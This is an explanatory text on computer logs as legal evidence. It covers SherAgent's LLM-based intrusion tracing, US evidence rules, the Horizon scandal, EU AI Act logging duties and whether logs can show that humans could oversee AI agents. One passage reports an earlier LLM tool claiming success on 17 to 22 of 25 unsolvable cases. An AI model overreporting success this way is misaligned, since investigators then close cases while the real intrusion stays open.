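Missing entries are common in real investigations. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), working with the security centre of a large internet company for *SherAgent*, found missing log data in 11.4% of cases. Causes included careless filtering or merging, unreliable collection and deliberate erasure. They tested DepImpact, a method that follows only recorded links, on 125 cases with broken chains and 50 with complete logs. It solved none of the broken cases. It found the right entry point in all 50 complete cases, but also returned wrong ones in 41 of them.

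SherAgent uses a language model to search for connections in the text of log entries. In one case, a Python program contacted a malicious address, but the log had no record of Python running the script responsible. The text of other commands showed that someone had unpacked a downloaded archive and renamed a document from it as a Python script, so SherAgent linked that script to the contact. It marks such a link as a "potential correlation" so readers can distinguish it from a recorded one.

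In three trials, SherAgent found the entry point in 110 to 113 of the 125 broken cases. The company's previous tool, which used a language model with less guidance, found it in 65 to 74. Li and colleagues also tested 25 cases in which the evidence was too poor for anyone to find the answer. The previous tool reported success in 17 to 22 of these, and SherAgent in two or three. This comparison is biased against the previous tool, because they picked cases in which it had already reported success.

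A confident wrong answer can lead a company to close the case while the real entry point stays open. Li and colleagues cite the logistics company Toll Group, which failed to find how attackers got in during an intrusion in early 2020. That May, it suffered a second ransomware attack, in which the attackers stole 200 GB of data.

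## What courts and regulators require of recordings

Courts decide whether a recording is *admissible*, meaning that the judge or jury may consider it, and what *weight* it deserves, meaning how far they should believe it. Suppose a patient sues Dr Okafor's hospital over a leaked diagnosis, and the patient's lawyer offers the access log as evidence. The log's soundness, completeness and protection against tampering matter to both decisions, but the court can admit it on fairly weak evidence of any of them.

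| Requirement | To get the log admitted | When the court weighs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Some evidence that the system gives accurate results, or that the hospital keeps such records routinely | How often entries are false, and whether other evidence fits this one |
| Complete | Gaps rarely keep a log out | How much a missing entry proves |
| Tamper-proof | Enough evidence that this is the hospital's log | Who could have changed it, and whether anyone would have noticed |

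The easy test for admission relies on the other side to expose a bad log at trial. They can do that only if they can find out enough about the recorder to challenge it.

### Getting a log admitted in the United States

The lawyer must first *authenticate* the log, or show that it is what the lawyer claims it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. Testimony from the technician who exported the file is usually enough. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the lawyer can also authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result.

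That rule seems to mix the question of whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate, since a log can be the hospital's genuine log and still be wrong. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses a 2025 memo to the federal rule-makers about this overlap. The memo warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

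The next obstacle is *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. American courts have mostly held that an entry a machine produces by itself isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. If a nurse types "patient discharged 14:00", however, the lawyer needs an exception to the rule. The usual one is the business-records exception in Rule 803(6), which has five conditions:

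- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.
- The organisation kept the record in the course of its regular activity.
- Making such records was its regular practice.
- A custodian or other qualified person confirms all this, in testimony or in a written certificate.
- The other side does not show that the source of the information, or the way the record came about, makes it untrustworthy.

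The reasoning behind the exception is that an organisation depends on its routine records and so has a motive to keep them accurate. This is convincing for a discharge time that the next shift will act on, but less so for an audit log that nobody reads until something goes wrong.

Under Rule 803(7), a party may use the absence of a record as evidence that something didn't happen, provided the organisation regularly kept records of that kind. The hospital could therefore offer its empty log to show that Okafor never read patient 41's file. The judge or jury would then decide how much the empty log proves.

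American law also has a "rule of completeness", Rule 106, but it concerns which parts of a record the jury sees. If one party shows the jury part of a record, the other can insist on including any other part that the jury ought in fairness to see at the same time. This stops a lawyer from showing only the damaging entries, but it doesn't help if the recorder never wrote an entry.

### Certificates and matching hashes

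Since December 2017, a party has usually been able to authenticate a computer record with a certificate signed by a qualified person, without bringing a technician to court. The other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and the certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate describes a "process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing hashes.

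Suppose an examiner copies the hospital's log on 3 June and computes its hash. If the file the lawyer offers at trial has the same hash, it is in practice identical to the examiner's copy, so nobody has changed "41" to "14" since 3 June.

The match is not evidence about anything before that date. If an administrator changed the entry in May, the examiner copied the forged log and the hashes will still match. They would also match if the recorder had written a false entry or dropped a true one. To rule out a change in May, the hospital would need an earlier hash, preferably one kept by an outside party.

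A mismatch shows only that the two files differ somewhere. The difference could be a single irrelevant character that a program added when somebody opened the file.

The other side can still object that information certified under Rule 902(13) is unreliable. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, cites the rule's official note on this point.

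### A stricter rule for AI output?

Rule 702 requires expert testimony in federal court to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could avoid these requirements by offering an AI system's output through a witness who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output itself.

The rule isn't in force, and its prospects look poor. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the term would literally include a computer printout.

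In May 2026 the committee revised the draft so that it covers only artificial intelligence. The party offering the output would have to notify the other side in advance and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain it. The committee did not put the revised rule forward because it first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and advise on whether a rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the original proposal did not survive public comment.

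Even if adopted, the revised rule would probably not affect most event logs. It applies to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and only where a person giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. It might cover a car's classification of a shape in the road as a pedestrian, but not an entry stating that an account opened a file at 21:09. Under the draft note, judges assessing evidence covered by the rule should look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

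The committee has also drafted a rule on *deepfakes*, convincing recordings fabricated with AI. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it was fabricated. The party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

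It is unclear how urgent this is. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of federal judges in which only 15 of 931 respondents said that a litigant had challenged a recording as a deepfake. The survey can't count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa also describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the recording as fake.

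The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge to a recording, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and whether other evidence contradicts the recording, so a party with a genuine recording but no record of how it was kept could have trouble defending it.

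### From section 69 to the presumption

English criminal courts used to have a stricter rule for computer records than American courts have now. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of its contents unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at all relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

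The section was less demanding in practice than it sounds. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working was enough. The detective was familiar with the tills but was not a computer expert, and could hardly have known of a hidden bug.

In 1997 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It thought the requirement was increasingly impractical for large networks, and relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entered wrongly. Parliament repealed it in 1999. Since 2000, courts have applied a common law presumption that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

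The presumption is rebuttable. If the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was. A defendant who can't show this must argue the case as if the log's entries were true.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system, run by the technology company Fujitsu, that the Post Office introduced across its branches from 1999. Subpostmasters, who managed local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster and in many cases itself brought a prosecution.

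Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

Some of Horizon's entries were false. At the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again in an entry that looked like any other, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

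In December 2019, in a civil case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. The judge also found that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust.

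Tamper-evident logging might have exposed the remote changes, provided Fujitsu did not hold the keys, but it wouldn't have caught the software bugs.

In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss. By the spring of 2024, courts had overturned about a hundred convictions through individual appeals. Parliament then quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, and Scotland passed its own law.

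The public inquiry led by retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could produce errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data were always accurate. The inquiry heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

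The Court of Appeal's main criticism concerned disclosure, so the presumption wasn't the only cause of these convictions. The two problems made each other worse, because the presumption left the defendants to find a fault in Horizon while the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of the information that would have revealed one.

### Should courts presume that computers work?

The main argument for the presumption is that trials would take longer and cost more, for little benefit, if prosecutors had to prove that a phone was working before they could use a text message. Nearly every criminal case now includes some computer evidence, and most of it is undisputed. A minister made this argument in April 2024, in a passage quoted in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, replied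 that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it can hardly be allowed to remain above the law.

Critics mostly object that defendants can't realistically rebut the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the task "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". Subpostmasters lacked the technical and accounting skills to find faults in Horizon. A defendant also needs access to a system to find evidence of a fault, but may need evidence of a fault to persuade a court to order access.

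The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby would reverse the presumption so that courts could exclude unreliable evidence more easily. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, he expects insurers to help close the gap between the reliability that courts want and what manufacturers provide. He may be optimistic about insurers, but reversing the presumption would at least put the burden on the party that can inspect the system.

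In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Thimbleby made a less drastic proposal. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known errors, its security arrangements and any audits. It would have to prove that the system was reliable in the case at hand only if this material raised doubts. This seems the better approach for event logs. A list of known bugs and of people with permission to alter entries would have helped a subpostmaster far more than a certificate that Horizon was working.

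The Ministry of Justice has considered limiting any reform to evidence that software *generates*, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding evidence that a device *captures*, such as photographs and breathalyser readouts. Event logs can contain both kinds. The English speed cameras took genuine photographs of cars, but the software combined them with the wrong speed limit.

Reform was still incomplete in 2026. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the amendment and argued in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made such safeguards more important.

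By the next debate, on 10 March, discussion had moved to the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how the parties prepare and conduct a case. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, welcomed the minister's engagement but said relying on these rules would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Kidron called the approach a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant would access the system that produced the evidence (both speeches are on Parallel Parliament). The bill became law on 8 May.

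The same debate showed that the problem is older than Horizon. Some subpostmasters were convicted on figures from Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first of these cases was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Courts take whatever records exist, but regulators can require someone to make them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires records for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An AI agent that only sorts someone's email would usually not be considered high-risk.

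Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

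Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Each is responsible only for logs it controls, so someone with a complaint may first have to find out who holds them.

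| Requirement | What these articles cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing specific | Accuracy of entries, clock error, testing of the recorder |
| Complete | The purposes that logs must serve, and minimum contents for remote biometric identification | A list of required events for other systems, and any duty to report lost entries |
| Tamper-proof | A minimum retention period | Protection against alteration, and a copy with an outside holder |

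A provider could comply with the retention rule even if its own administrators can edit the log freely. The UN rule for automated driving does require protection against manipulation. Six months of retention is also short for litigation. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the victims' side began asking for the data four years after the crash.

Technical standards are meant to supply some of the missing detail. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. At the end of 2025, the two most relevant standards were still drafts: the international ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging, and the European prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight.

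The slow progress on standards also affected the timetable. The Act set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (July 2026) advised anyone relying on the dates to check them against the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

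### Questions that an action log cannot answer

Janssen's report is mainly about a different weakness of logging rules. A log can be sound, complete under its own specification and protected against changes, yet lack the information needed to decide a legal question. Janssen considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether an agent had valid authority when it acted. A record *E* answers a question *D* only if there is some procedure *f* for which

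*f*(*E*) = the true answer to *D*

in every case the question covers. It follows that if two different courses of events would leave the same record but require different answers, no procedure can work, however clever the investigator.

One of Janssen's examples is an *information barrier* in a company. Agent A may read a deal room, which holds confidential information that could move share prices. Agent B may send messages to the trading desk. A bare action log might contain these entries:

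- 10:02, agent A read file 7 in the deal room, permitted
- 10:06, agent B sent message 31 to the trading desk, permitted

A may have summarised the file for B, who then passed the summary on, or B's message may have been about a broken printer. The record would contain the same two entries in either case, so they don't show whether the barrier held. Janssen would add labels that identify file 7 as confidential and the trading desk as a place where its contents may not go, along with a provenance link that shows whether the message drew on the file. An investigator would need the link to know that information had moved and the labels to know that it was protected.

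Janssen also asks whether a human could have intervened. This matters under Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A log showing that an agent made a permitted payment at 14:05:10 doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped it. The record would also have to show who had authority to cancel the payment at that moment, when they received the details, and how long the cancel button worked. If the details arrived at 14:05:04 and the reviewer needed 40 seconds to read them, the reviewer had formal control for six seconds but no real opportunity to intervene.

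The general criterion is that a record must contain both the legal category of each event and the relation between events that the answer depends on. Janssen presents this as necessary but not sufficient. A company can label a confidential file as public or leave out an incriminating link. Some transfers also go unrecorded, for example when an employee reads information on one screen and types it into another system.

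Calling the criterion necessary is a little too strong if it applies to the log alone. Investigators routinely combine a log with other evidence, as with the room plan in the vase case. Even years later, a separate list of confidential files could supply the label for file 7. The provenance link is much harder to recover afterwards, so recording it at the time is more important than recording the label. Janssen also concedes that the criterion would be trivial if real systems already recorded both features. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases, with either a bare log, a log with provenance links, or a log with both links and labels. It would then compare how many questions each panel answers correctly. The report has no results from it yet.

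### Agreeing on the evidence in advance

Companies that do business with each other can settle these choices when they draw up a contract instead of leaving them to a court, as the French computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer and colleagues proposed around 2010. The parties would list the failures that might lead to a dispute, agree who is liable for each, and specify precisely which log entries would count as evidence of it. They would also decide who keeps each log, so that no party has sole control of the evidence against it.

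A hospital buying an AI agent to order laboratory tests could agree with the seller, in the contract, to use the laboratory's log to settle whether an order arrived and the agent's tool log to settle what the order contained. The engineers would then know before the first order what to record, and neither side could later object that the other had chosen a log that favored its own case.

Such an agreement doesn't bind outsiders, so it wouldn't help a patient harmed by a wrong test or a pedestrian hit by a car. It can also be unfair if one party writes it. A large company could insist that its own log is conclusive, which would leave a small supplier worse off than a defendant facing the English presumption, which can be rebutted.
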